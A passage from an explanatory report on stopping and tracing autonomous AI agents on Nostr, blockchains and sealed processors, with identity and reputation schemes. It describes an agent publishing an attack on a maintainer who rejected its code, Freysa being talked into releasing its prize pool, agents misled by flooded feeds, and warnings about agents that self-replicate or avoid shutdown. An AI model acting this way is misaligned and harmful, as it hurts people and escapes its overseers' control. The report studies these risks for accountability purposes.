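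Larsen and Moghaddam found in *NostrAgent* (2026) that neither Clawstr nor agentstr, a toolkit for building agents, specifies how to replace an agent's key without losing the agent's identity. They built a prototype that specifies how to do this and also links the agent's key to its operator's.

### When is it enough to stop listening?

Ignoring spam is usually enough, because spam harms readers by wasting their attention. Once Ben's app hides it, copies elsewhere hardly matter to him. Relay operators still pay to store it, but they can delete their own copies.

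Defamation is different because the harm depends on what other people read. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator later contacted the maintainer, but anonymously, so the maintainer still had no named person to hold responsible. Had this happened on Nostr, the maintainer could have muted the agent to avoid seeing its posts, but colleagues and future employers could still have read the attack. The maintainer would have had to ask every relay to delete it.

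Web-of-trust filters would hide such an attack from some readers. They wouldn't stop a trusted person from repeating it, and they don't check whether a claim is true.

A fraudulent agent that asks for deposits can also keep making money after 99% of users have muted it, as long as a few of the rest believe it. The people who most need protection may be newcomers, who follow too few accounts for friends' reports or trust scores to help them.

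An operator who is willing to help can partly remedy the harm. Ines could ask the five relays to delete her agent's false claim about the exchange, although relays can ignore a Nostr "deletion request". She could also post a correction signed with the agent's key, which would reach many of the agent's followers but not necessarily the traders who had already sold.

If the agent's operator is unknown or unwilling to act, the exchange has to write to the relays. NIP-11 lets each relay list a contact for abuse reports, but it also says that relay operators have "no obligation to respond to direct messages". They may have legal duties, but even a relay that complies can delete only its own copy.

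## Can anyone stop an agent that holds its own keys on a blockchain?

Public evidence suggests that somebody could still stop most agents that hold their own keys, because an agent has to run on a computer, use a model and spend money that other people will accept. Recovering money it has already spent is much harder. The person who launched the agent may have given up the power to stop it, and the companies that still have that power may not know the agent exists.

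Suppose Ines had put her trading agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor, and kept no copy of its private key. When she woke up and found it selling tokens because of a false rumour, she wouldn't be able to move the remaining money to safety. She could stop paying for the machine, unless the agent paid the rent from its own wallet.

### Six layers between the cables and the agent

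*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses "override power" to mean the ability to stop or change a system. An agent is sovereign when no single party has that power over it. Sovereignty is different from autonomy. An agent on an ordinary cloud server may make every decision itself, but the hosting company can still switch it off. It may also be impossible for any one party to stop a program that follows rigid rules and makes no decisions of its own.

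Hu and Rong trace an agent's sovereignty to its infrastructure, which they divide into six layers. The bottom layer is cables and data centres, and the second is the internet's protocols, which can route data around a break. The third is the blockchain, which holds the agent's money. The fourth is the decentralised compute market, which supplies the hardware, and the fifth is the TEE, which isolates the program. The top layer is the agent, with its model, memory and keys.

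They call this infrastructure's resistance to collapse or intervention by a single party "infrastructural hardness". It increases when many independent machines run the program, when only the agent has its keys, when nobody can edit the code or change the rules alone, and when the agent has enough money to survive losing a supplier. An agent that would be easy to stop on an ordinary cloud server would be hard to stop on a decentralised network, regardless of how capable its model is.

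Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" up the layers of infrastructure that an agent runs on. Their main concern is that the people and companies behind each layer have grounds to disclaim responsibility for the layers above. The cable company doesn't inspect traffic, and internet providers carry encrypted data that they can't read. Validators process transactions without judging their purpose. Neither the owner of the hardware nor the manufacturer of its trusted execution environment (TEE) can see into the program sealed inside. Only the agent remains, and no court can fine or imprison it.

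Hu and Rong's argument is fairly convincing about who can see what an agent is doing, but much less convincing about who can stop it. Most of the reasons they give for why people can't intervene amount to not knowing what the agent does, and nobody needs to know that to shut it down. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program's secrets and prevents tampering, but the machine's owner can still switch it off. Hu and Rong also write that a validator who refuses particular transactions would violate the protocol's rules and face penalties, but on Ethereum, the validator who proposes a block can leave out any transaction and loses only the fee.

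The agent also needs every layer to work, so its chances depend on how many substitutes it has at each one. Suppose it needs a model from one of three vendors and a machine from one of 20 hosts, and each vendor and host independently has a 90% chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one host accepts it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, but the chance that at least one model vendor does is only 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The agent therefore gets both about 24% of the time. With 20 model vendors instead of three, that would rise to 77%. Adding a thousand validators to the blockchain would make no difference to this agent, because its main constraint is the small number of model vendors.

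### What a sealed processor proves

A program can create its private key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the processor encrypts the program's memory. When the agent makes a payment, the program signs the transaction inside the TEE and sends out only the signed result.

Remote attestation lets outsiders check this. The processor computes a hash of the program's code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the code they expect. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, a genuine chip is running that code, unless someone has broken the chip's protection.

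A matching hash doesn't show that the code is good. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the research consortium IC3, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out that the person checking has to know what code the hash stands for. If the code is secret, attestation proves only that some unknown code ran correctly. They suggest having a language model inside a TEE inspect the secret code and publish a score, but they don't know how reliable such audits would be against code written to fool the model.

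Reading an agent's code can show whether somebody is still in charge of it. A developer told Hu, Liu and Rong (*Trustless Autonomy*, 2025) that his company lets the holder of a single key, a group of signers or a token vote control updates to a sealed agent. Whoever holds that single key could replace the agent's program, so the agent would not be sovereign even if it were advertised that way.

Even published code that works as described may call a model whose answers nobody can predict. If that model runs on a vendor's computers, the attestation covers only the program that calls it. Newer Nvidia chips can seal the model too, which slows a small model by less than 7%, according to Allen and colleagues. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists attestation across chains of agents as an open problem, which matters when a sealed agent delegates part of its work to other agents.

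The seal can also fail. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations using software alone. Another attack, TEE.Fail, needs physical access to the machine. Allen and colleagues explain that chipmakers design today's server TEEs to resist hostile software and rely on the cloud company to guard the hardware. That reliance is poorly suited to a decentralised compute market, where the hardware may be in a stranger's home. A hardware owner or a police force with the right machine and enough skill might recover an agent's key, but nobody could count on that in an emergency.

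### Truth Terminal's human wallet-holder

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, launched on X in June 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. The chatbot then promoted GOAT, a joke token that its fans had created, and the token's value rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Hu, Liu and Rong describe the bot as managing its own wallet and call it the first crypto millionaire.

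Ayrey controlled the wallet. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* notes that the bot could produce only text and memes, so it couldn't create or trade tokens. It also quotes Ayrey as writing that the wallet "is managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity. Ayrey could therefore stop both the program and the spending, and X could suspend the account.

Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of another joke token privately, on condition that the buyer held them responsibly (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*). According to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), he is building a non-profit foundation around the bot, meant to ensure its autonomy safely until governments give AIs legal rights. The foundation could also be useful to anyone the bot harms, since it would be an organisation with an address and some money.

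### Freysa's prize money

Freysa was an agent that guarded a pool of cryptocurrency in a public game. Players paid to send it messages, and anyone who persuaded it to release the money would win. Hu and Rong count it as sovereign within this one domain, because people could change its decisions about the money only by persuading it.

In November 2024, on the 482nd attempt, someone got the AI agent Freysa to transfer about $47,000 by telling it that its command for paying money out was really for receiving money. The organisers later ran further rounds.

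The agent itself approved the payment that emptied the pool, so nobody had to steal a key, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) would not have prevented it. Getting the agent to approve the payment was the aim of the game. If the pool had held people's savings, the rule against human interference would have protected the person who took them.

### Spore.fun and its off switch

Spore.fun is the strongest of the three cases. Marvin Tong of Phala, a decentralised computing network, built it so that AI agents would compete and reproduce. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) presents it as an experiment in artificial life, a field whose closed simulations have tended to stop producing anything new after an initial burst.

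Each agent issues its own token on the blockchain Solana and keeps its keys in a TEE. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two "children" once its token reaches a valuation of $500,000, and the token's holders vote on what the children should be like. The experiment had produced three generations by January 2025. Phala, whose servers host the agents, says that unsuccessful agents destroy themselves.

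The agents were easy to mislead. A developer told Hu, Liu and Rong that adversaries had flooded one agent's Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until it acted as if it owned the token.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong say that even the original developers could not terminate a SPORE.FUN agent or access its keys. But the same developer had told researchers in the earlier study, "We added a kill-switch to SPORE.FUN." If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running the agent. Both accounts can be true if the rule runs automatically and nobody can choose which agent it stops. It's a poor rule for preventing harm, though, because it would shut down a harmless agent whose token kept falling but leave a fraudulent one running if its token held its value.

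A better-designed limit can let an agent run without interference for a limited time and then return control to people. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes tee_hee_he, an agent whose passwords for X and Ethereum stayed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) during its run. A timed release let people recover the passwords afterwards.

Agents as independent as Spore.fun's may be fairly rare. Another IC3 paper looked at more than 1,900 projects that claimed to combine AI agents with cryptocurrency. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously, although their tokens were worth more than $3 billion in total.

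Few agents seem able to support themselves. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with agents on the open internet, no agent earned income outside an assigned task until day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for one agent's book of essays. An agent with a large endowment could keep running on it for years, but the simplest way to stop many others may be to stop funding them.

### What the people who build these agents want

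Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited the interviewees by emailing known developers and asking for referrals. They also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference. Most of the interviewees were developers or founders, several at companies that sell decentralised computing, so they had a commercial interest in the idea. The study is good evidence of how builders think, but it can't show how common each view is, and it did not set out to interview people the agents had harmed.

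The main motive was distrust of people. Creators of a new token often sell their holdings suddenly and leave other investors with the loss. One interviewee said that investors trust an agent's token because no human has the keys. Another wanted proof that nobody could hijack an agent after people had deposited money with it. Others liked the idea of an agent that carries out a group's spending policy in public and doesn't need someone to wake up at night to sign a payment.

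The weakest of these arguments is one developer's claim that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Language models can deceive people, and even an honest model can repeat someone else's lie.

The builders disagreed about how decentralised their agents were. One pointed out that the models aren't on the blockchain and that the agents talk to people on centralised platforms. Another said that most current agents would fail if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services.

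They had no shared answer on responsibility. Several stressed that punishment means nothing to an agent, which has no body and may not remember its mistakes. One wanted to separate owners from agents and make ownership revocable, but worried about hacking. The clearest answer came from a developer whose agent had become associated with a coin that someone else launched. His team controlled whether the agent kept running, he said, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does." Control is a sensible place to start, because whoever can stop an agent can prevent further harm, though courts may not agree that control alone decides who is responsible. Tying responsibility to control also gives builders a reason to give up that control.

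Some people wanted humans to be able to regain control of an agent. One suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, but warned that it's technically very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start up again elsewhere.

### The IC3 warning

In a June 2026 survey, Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape from its restricted environment and copy itself.

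In tests, AI models made live copies of themselves on the same machine but did less well at spreading to outside computers. They managed many of the component tasks, such as starting up a rented server, but did not complete the whole sequence and struggled especially with identity checks. Models have improved quickly, so these tests may already understate what an agent can do. The results still suggest that a hosting company's routine check on new customers is a useful barrier, though only where sellers carry it out.

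An agent could become unstoppable without being malicious. Allen and colleagues note that training often fails to capture exactly what people want, and that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown may be useful to agents with very different goals. They leave open how anyone could reliably detect and stop such an agent on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene.

According to the same survey, a wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but whoever runs the server can still turn the agent off. Automatic payment also doesn't require a blockchain. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) reports that several card and payment companies now let agents buy things through ordinary accounts.

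### Who could still step in

Eight kinds of outsider could restrict an agent even if its operator can't or won't. Only the Bluesky case in the table involved an AI agent, but the other cases show that these powers exist and roughly how quickly people can use them.

| Who could act | What they could do to an agent | An earlier use of the power | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Stop answering its requests | Anthropic cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its models, June 2025 | Less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf |
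| Compute seller | Switch off the machine | The German host Hetzner blocked about 1,000 Solana validators, November 2022 | Same day |
| TEE maker | Stop vouching for a type of chip | Intel closed its original attestation service, April 2025 | Months of notice |
| Social platform | Suspend its account | Bluesky suspended the conference agent Amebo, March 2026 | Overnight |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its balance | Circle froze about $75,000 after the US sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, August 2022 | About a day |
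| Exchange | Freeze money it deposits | Binance recovered $5.8 million stolen from the game network Ronin, April 2022 | Same day the money arrived, a month after the theft |
| Website or node provider | Refuse to pass on its transactions | Infura and Alchemy blocked requests involving Tornado Cash, August 2022 | About a day |
| Validators together | Ignore its transactions or rewrite the ledger | Sui's validators froze about $160 million after a theft, May 2025 | Same day |

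The model provider has one of the most effective ways to stop an agent. Hu, Liu and Rong note that banning an account can halt an agent instantly. But an agent that uses a downloadable model doesn't need that provider. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a design project about agents that outlive their owners, Hu and Long (2026) point out that some services already sell the use of such models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. The provider's power therefore depends on its model being better than the downloadable ones at whatever the agent does.

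A compute seller can stop the machine without breaking its seal, but this power has limits. In the Hetzner case, more than a fifth of Solana's validators by weight went offline, and the network carried on because the rest were elsewhere. The same shutdown would have stopped an agent on one rented machine, but perhaps not one with copies at several hosts. If the machine holds the only copy of the key, switching it off also makes the agent's money unrecoverable for everyone, including anyone the agent owes.

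TEE makers can do the least about a particular agent. They can't access an individual sealed program, and withdrawing support for a type of chip would also affect every bank or hospital that used it. As more companies make such chips, each company's decision to withdraw support matters less.

The social platform matters most to agents like Truth Terminal, whose influence came from its audience on X. Such an agent would depend less on any one company if it posted through Nostr relays, but it would have to rebuild its audience there.

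Most agents pay each other in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady price, usually one US dollar. Allen and colleagues note that the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. An agent could hold ether instead, which has no issuer, but its ability to pay rent would then depend on a price that can fall 10% in a day. A freeze only stops the money from moving, and victims would still need a court or the issuer to get it back.

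Exchanges are a good place to intercept money because people use them to turn cryptocurrency into dollars. US rules treat exchanges as money transmitters, with duties that ordinary users don't have. But an agent that can buy everything it needs with cryptocurrency may never use one. Node providers, the companies that connect apps to a blockchain, are even easier to avoid, since anyone can keep a copy of the ledger and send transactions directly.

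Validators have the most far-reaching power, but they also have the most reason not to use it. Sui's validators were able to agree within hours because there are only around a hundred of them. On Ethereum, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, arranging a change to the ledger that returned the money took 33 days. Some people rejected the change and kept the old version running as a separate currency. Both cases involved very large thefts, and validators are unlikely to step in when an agent has spread a rumour about a small exchange.

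Someone the agent has harmed may struggle to work out whom to ask for help. A stablecoin issuer, an exchange, a node provider or a group of validators needs only the agent's blockchain address to act, and that address is public. The model provider and the compute seller would need to know which customer is behind the address, which is harder to find out when the agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). So if the agent holds a stablecoin, the issuer is often the best first contact, even though switching off the machine would stop the agent more completely.

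None of these responses is fast enough to undo a trade. An agent can sell a token in seconds, and the quickest responses in the table took hours. Outside intervention can limit what an agent does later, but preventing the first loss depends on limits set before launch.

### Is it worth making agents hard to stop?

There are good reasons to want money that nobody can seize. A relief fund might support dissidents whose government would order a bank to close the fund's account. A grant programme might want to assure applicants that its founders can't divert the money to their friends. Depositors may fear that the person who set up an investment fund will steal their money. Allen and colleagues accept that neutrality and resistance to censorship are advantages of blockchain payments.

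Those arguments work best for a simple smart contract, because people can read its rules before they put money in and it will do the same thing every time. The arguments are much weaker for an agent built on a language model, because reading its code doesn't tell anyone what it will decide. Freysa was instructed to keep its money, but a user's message persuaded it to pay out. If nobody can correct an agent like that, its depositors are protected from the founder but not from the next user who persuades it to give the money away.

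Hu, Liu and Rong describe this as a dilemma, since an emergency switch would bring back the human control that builders wanted to remove. That is partly right, but the power to pause an agent is different from the power to take its money. If any three members of a group of five could pause the agent, but none could withdraw its funds, the founder still couldn't take the deposits. The group could also act if the agent started paying the wrong people.

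This wouldn't fully satisfy the dissidents, whose government might find three of the five and force them to press the button. Spreading the group across several countries would help, though it would also slow a justified pause. A fund facing that threat may have good reason to accept a payment system that nobody can stop, but it has much less reason to let a language model decide where the payments go.

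## Can an agent be tied to a person who answers for it?

People can trace an agent to its operator if the operator cooperates, or if a company or government has checked who the operator is and kept a record. Most identity schemes on open networks require neither and link the agent only to an account, a wallet or a domain name. Anyone the agent harms must then work out who is behind the agent.

Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop warned of a growing "traceability crisis", because login and logging systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind every action. Several wanted "responsibility anchors", meaning identity markers and records that stay with an agent wherever it goes.

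### Four questions about identity

"Agent identity" can refer to whether something is a machine, whether it is the same machine as before, who runs it, or what that person authorised it to do.

A bot label on the false bankruptcy claim that Ines's agent posted would show the exchange that software wrote it. A valid Nostr signature would show that the sender holds the same key as the account that posted last month's market reports, although Ines could have changed the model or given someone the key since then. The exchange would need her name to know whom to contact, and a record of her instructions to know whether she had allowed the agent to post about failing companies.

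### Operators who name themselves

Bluesky's automation label answers only the first question. *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, a draft by @penny.hailey.at, would answer more by having each agent publish one record at a fixed place in its account, where any app could find it. The record would have to declare that the account is an AI, name the responsible person or organisation, and list what the agent can do, such as posting or following. It could also give the model, the agent's purpose, its limits, and whether a human approves each action. @penny.hailey.at is itself an AI agent and names its operator.

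The operator field holds a Bluesky handle or account identifier, so it may lead only to another pseudonym. The draft also doesn't require the named operator to confirm the link, so a malicious agent could name a stranger as its operator. Requiring a matching record in the operator's own account would fix this fairly easily. The draft openly relies on honest reporting and aims to help trustworthy agents stand out.

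Moltbook, a social network for agents, asks owners to confirm that an agent is theirs by posting about it on X, which publicly connects the agent to the owner's X account. By the site's count in June 2026, about 207,000 of its 2.9 million registered agents, or 7%, had a verified human owner. In February, the security firm Wiz had found that 1.5 million agents belonged to 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each.

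A claim post on Moltbook could show who had registered an agent, but for a while nobody could be sure that the agent or its owner had written what appeared under its name. A reporter posted as an agent by copying the commands that agents use. Around the same time, an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

### Identifiers that outsiders can look up

Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in 2024, in their paper on visibility and in *IDs for AI Systems*. The second paper proposes an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session. It compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other planes of the same type. A customer could look up an agent's safety certificates, and someone it had harmed could find out whom to investigate or whom to ask to shut it down.

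This works best when a company deploys the agent, because the company can issue the identifier and keep the records. Ines has no such company, so she might use a domain name instead. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a system that connects an agent's name to a domain, a certificate and a public log, so others can check whom they are dealing with. The specifications are still drafts. The Linux Foundation took on the project on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026).

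One of several competing proposals, from the domain company Identity Digital, aims to keep a responsible party traceable even after the agent's key or the domain's owner changes. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined that effort in July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*. In another proposal, called Groundmark, an identity service confirms the operator's details and must disclose how it checked them. The internet's main standards body held a special session on the subject in July but had not formed a working group when Domain Brief published *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*.

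A domain is more useful than a bare key because someone had to buy it, and the seller usually has payment details that a court can ask for. But many agents can share one domain. The domain then leads only to whoever runs the service, who may not know the individual operators.

### Signed permission from a person

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and others, 2025) addresses the fourth question with a design that extends the technology behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. The design uses three signed records, called tokens. The first comes from an identity provider and identifies the user. The second identifies the agent. The third gives that agent the user's permission to act for them, within stated limits and for a limited time.

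Suppose Ines lets her agent trade up to $200 a day on one market until the end of December. When the agent sends an order, the market checks the signatures, confirms that Ines hasn't withdrawn her permission, and compares the order with the limit. It refuses an order for $300. If a permitted trade causes trouble, the market has evidence that it came from Ines's agent and that she had authorised trades of that size.

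A grant like this permits certain kinds of action but can't ensure that the agent does them well. If Ines had also let the agent post market news, its permissions would have covered the bankruptcy claim. The grant would still help the exchange, because Ines would find it harder to deny that the agent was hers.

The larger problem is that someone has to check the grant. A regulated market has good reasons to do so, but a typical Nostr relay doesn't check who authorised a post, and an Ethereum validator checks who authorised a payment only by verifying the signature. Chains of agents make checking harder. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent may depend on an outside model, a data provider, a wallet company and other agents, and every important step would have to stay within what the first person authorised.

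Gong lists "Know Your Agent" as one way to keep someone accountable. The name comes from the know-your-customer checks that banks make before opening an account. For example, a payment company might check Ines's passport, record that a certain key belongs to her agent, and note what the agent may buy. A shop that received an order signed with that key could ask the company whether the agent was in good standing, without learning Ines's name.

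A company's identity check is probably the most dependable way to trace an agent to a person, because the company has seen the person's document and can give the name to a court. The check works only where a business controls access. On a blockchain, as Gong points out, software can trade from its own address without opening an account with a company.

### Ethereum's agent registry

Outside researchers have studied ERC-8004 more closely than any other agent identity scheme. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted it in August 2025 as a proposed Ethereum standard. It describes three registries, which are smart contracts that anyone can use. The first two went live in January 2026.

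The identity registry gives each agent a number and an ownership token, the same type used for digital collectibles. The token points to a registration file. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the file gives the agent's name, a description and a picture, and can list its wallets and the addresses where other software can reach it. The file has no field for the person or company that runs the agent. The owner can sell the token, and the buyer then gets the agent's number and ratings too.

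The reputation registry stores ratings. An earlier draft required the agent to authorise each reviewer, but in the deployed version anyone can leave a rating except the agent's owner and authorised managers. The validation registry is for stronger evidence, such as a report from someone who has repeated the agent's work. By 13 May 2026, it had not appeared on any of the three blockchains studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

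A developer on the standard's discussion page, *ERC-8004*, also pointed out that the agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it uses. An operator can therefore switch models, and the agent keeps its number and its good ratings even if it behaves quite differently.

### How many entries are working agents?

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 entries on three blockchains by 13 May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August, and an updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September. These counts should not be read as a growth curve because the researchers collected their data differently. Jin and colleagues' August totals for Ethereum and for Base, a cheaper blockchain connected to it, are lower than the May totals.

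Most entries are placeholders. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file listing at least one service for only about 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The number of working agents is probably lower, because the researchers didn't test whether the listed services responded.

The company ASPERN did run such a test and got an answer from 683 of 2,579 hosts. Its figures are only a rough indication, because they are undated and ASPERN sells data about agents.

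The first 10,000 entries on Ethereum appeared within eight hours on launch day. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, traced them to 394 wallets and could read the description files of only 72.

### How easy is it to fake a reputation?

Faking one costs almost nothing. The standard sets no common scale, so some reviewers give marks out of 5, others give marks out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of the ratings it is asked to include. If an agent has n ratings, one new rating can move the average to any target:

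new rating = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this trick, but Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent would still need only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90. The reviewer pays a transaction fee, typically $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

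An owner can get around the ban on rating their own agent by sending money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there. To look for signs of this, Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. By this test, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base were part of coordinated groups. Without those reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

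These percentages may be too high, since two strangers who withdrew money from the same cryptocurrency exchange could be mistaken for a group. But other evidence also casts doubt on the ratings. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. *Web3 x AI Agents* found that 108 addresses accounted for 29,626 ratings on BNB Smart Chain. Liu found that a single address had written 65.8% of the ratings for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum.

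The standard's designers warned about fake reviewers and didn't intend users to rely on the raw average alone. They expected other services to rate the reviewers and filter out the bad ones. Xiong and colleagues found that this filtering layer doesn't exist yet, but they didn't establish that anyone had lost money by trusting a fake score. Even honest ratings mainly help customers choose an agent and are little use for finding its operator.

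### If an identity costs a dollar

Cheap identities are a problem even when the ratings are honest. Suppose a new identity costs $1, and an agent with a good reputation can make $50 from one fraud before word gets around. Its operator makes $49, abandons the identity and buys another. Using many false identities in this way is a Sybil attack. If a share s of the identities succeed, the average profit on each is

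50 × s − 1

dollars, so the scheme pays as long as more than 2% succeed. A filter would have to stop more than 98% of them. Faking the reputation adds little to the cost, since 20 ratings on Base come to about five cents.

To make fraud unprofitable, an identity would have to cost more than everything a dishonest agent could take before people stopped trusting it. A price just over $50 would remove the profit from a single fraud, but an agent that could cheat ten customers before the first one complained would make $500. At the $50 price, an honest agent that did 1,000 jobs would pay about five cents a job, although paying upfront might put off a hobbyist like Ines.

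*AgentValve* (2026) points out that reputation scores don't limit that amount. It proposes limiting the total value that honest agents entrust to any part of the network, so that creating more identities there doesn't raise the total, much as with Nostr's trust scores.

Identifying the operator would also change the calculation. Suppose a fraudster who gets caught has to pay $250 in refunds and penalties, and let q be the chance of that happening. The expected profit from a fraud that succeeds is then

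50 − 1 − 250 × q

dollars, and it falls below zero once q is more than about 20%. So even fairly unreliable tracing could deter small frauds, provided that it leads to someone who can be made to pay. (A deposit that the operator forfeits after a fraud could have a similar effect.)

The right remedy also depends on who is creating the identities. *Web3 x AI Agents* found 264,877 addresses on BNB Smart Chain that registered about 1.2 agents each, which may be the work of people opening many wallets in the hope of free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Limiting the number of agents per address would stop the second group but not the first.

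The paper argues that neither registration fees nor proof of personhood would work against the second group. This is convincing for proof of personhood, because one real person can own dozens of agents, but less so for fees, since someone with 30 agents would pay 30 times as much as someone with one. But today's fees are evidently too low to have much effect. Ethereum has the third most entries even though it is by far the most expensive of these blockchains to register on.

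### Proof that a real person is involved

A personhood credential lets someone prove that they are a real and distinct person without giving their name. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes one scheme, Proof of Humanity. An applicant uploads a video of themselves, and an existing member vouches for them. Others then have a period in which to object, for instance because the applicant already has an account. With an added privacy tool, members can later prove they belong to the group without revealing which member they are.

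*Clear Human Web* (2026) relies on government identity instead. People with a state-issued identity in a digital wallet would receive tokens they could use to vouch for a program that visits a website. Each person would have a fixed number of identities per site in each period. If the limit were three, opening 2,000 accounts on a Mastodon server would require the allowances of at least 667 people.

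They could try to rent those allowances, and *Clear Human Web* concedes that its design only puts a price on doing so. A person can also obtain a token and then let an agent use the account. The credential is therefore a poor test of whether a human is typing, but it does mean a person has vouched for the agent. However, the scheme is designed to hide who that person is, including from the exchange.

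Agents can't have their own equivalent of a personhood credential. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that personhood schemes rely on a person's body or social ties, whereas an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost and present the copies as independent. Counting the people and companies behind the agents makes more sense.

| Scheme | Is it a machine? | Is it the same one? | Who runs it? | What may it do? |
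|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot flag or label | If the operator is honest | No | No | No |
| AT Protocol disclosure record | If the operator is honest | Same account | Whoever the record names, unchecked | Self-declared limits |
| Moltbook claim post | Weak check | Same account | An X account | No |
| Agent Name Service | Assumed | Same name and key | Holder of a domain | No |
| ERC-8004 | Assumed | Same entry; the model may change | A wallet address | No |
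| Personhood credential | No | Depends on the design | A real person, unnamed | No |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes, if the agent uses its token | Same agent token | A user known to an identity provider | Yes, within signed limits |
| Know Your Agent | Yes, for registered agents | Same registered key | A person or company that someone has checked | Often |

### Tracing Ines's agent

Suppose Ines registered her agent under ERC-8004 before it made the false claim. She paid a small fee from her wallet and published a file listing the agent's trading address and its Nostr key. The exchange now wants to find her.

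The exchange starts with the Nostr post and searches the registry for the key that signed it. The search may fail, because Ines didn't have to list the key. Anyone could also list someone else's key, so the exchange should check that the Nostr account links back to the registry entry.

The exchange can read the owner's wallet address on the blockchain from the entry and see whether the entry has been transferred, so Ines couldn't hide the earlier owner by selling it the next morning. But she could have given someone the private key. Algithami describes such a key as a transferable asset, and handing it over leaves no trace on the blockchain.

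The search is most likely to fail at the step from the wallet to a person. The registry doesn't have Ines's name, so the exchange needs to find a company that does. This might be the business that sold Ines her first cryptocurrency, the firm that rents her a server, or a platform that registered the agent for her. On Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registry entries and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses. A court could order such a company to hand over what it knows. But if Ines bought her cryptocurrency from a friend for cash and runs a downloadable model at home, there may be no such company.

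Once the exchange has Ines's name, it still has to show that she was running the agent that night. Without a signed grant, she could say that somebody had stolen the key.

Much of this work would be unnecessary if Ines had put an email address in the file. The standard allows this, and Liu found that a few entries included one. Requiring a contact field would be a modest improvement, because people could reach careless operators, though dishonest ones would enter a false address.

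### ETHOS and a global register

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a global registry for AI agents run through blockchains and DAOs (groups that decide by token votes). ETHOS would sort agents by their autonomy, the complexity of their decisions, their adaptability and their potential impact.

| Risk | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
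| Unacceptable | Warfare, mass surveillance, manipulation | Ban, with severe penalties |
| High | Medical diagnosis, court decisions, financial management | Strict oversight, audits, continuous monitoring |
| Moderate | Customer service, education, workplace tools | Disclosure to users, privacy and bias checks |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, games | Self-certification and basic compliance |

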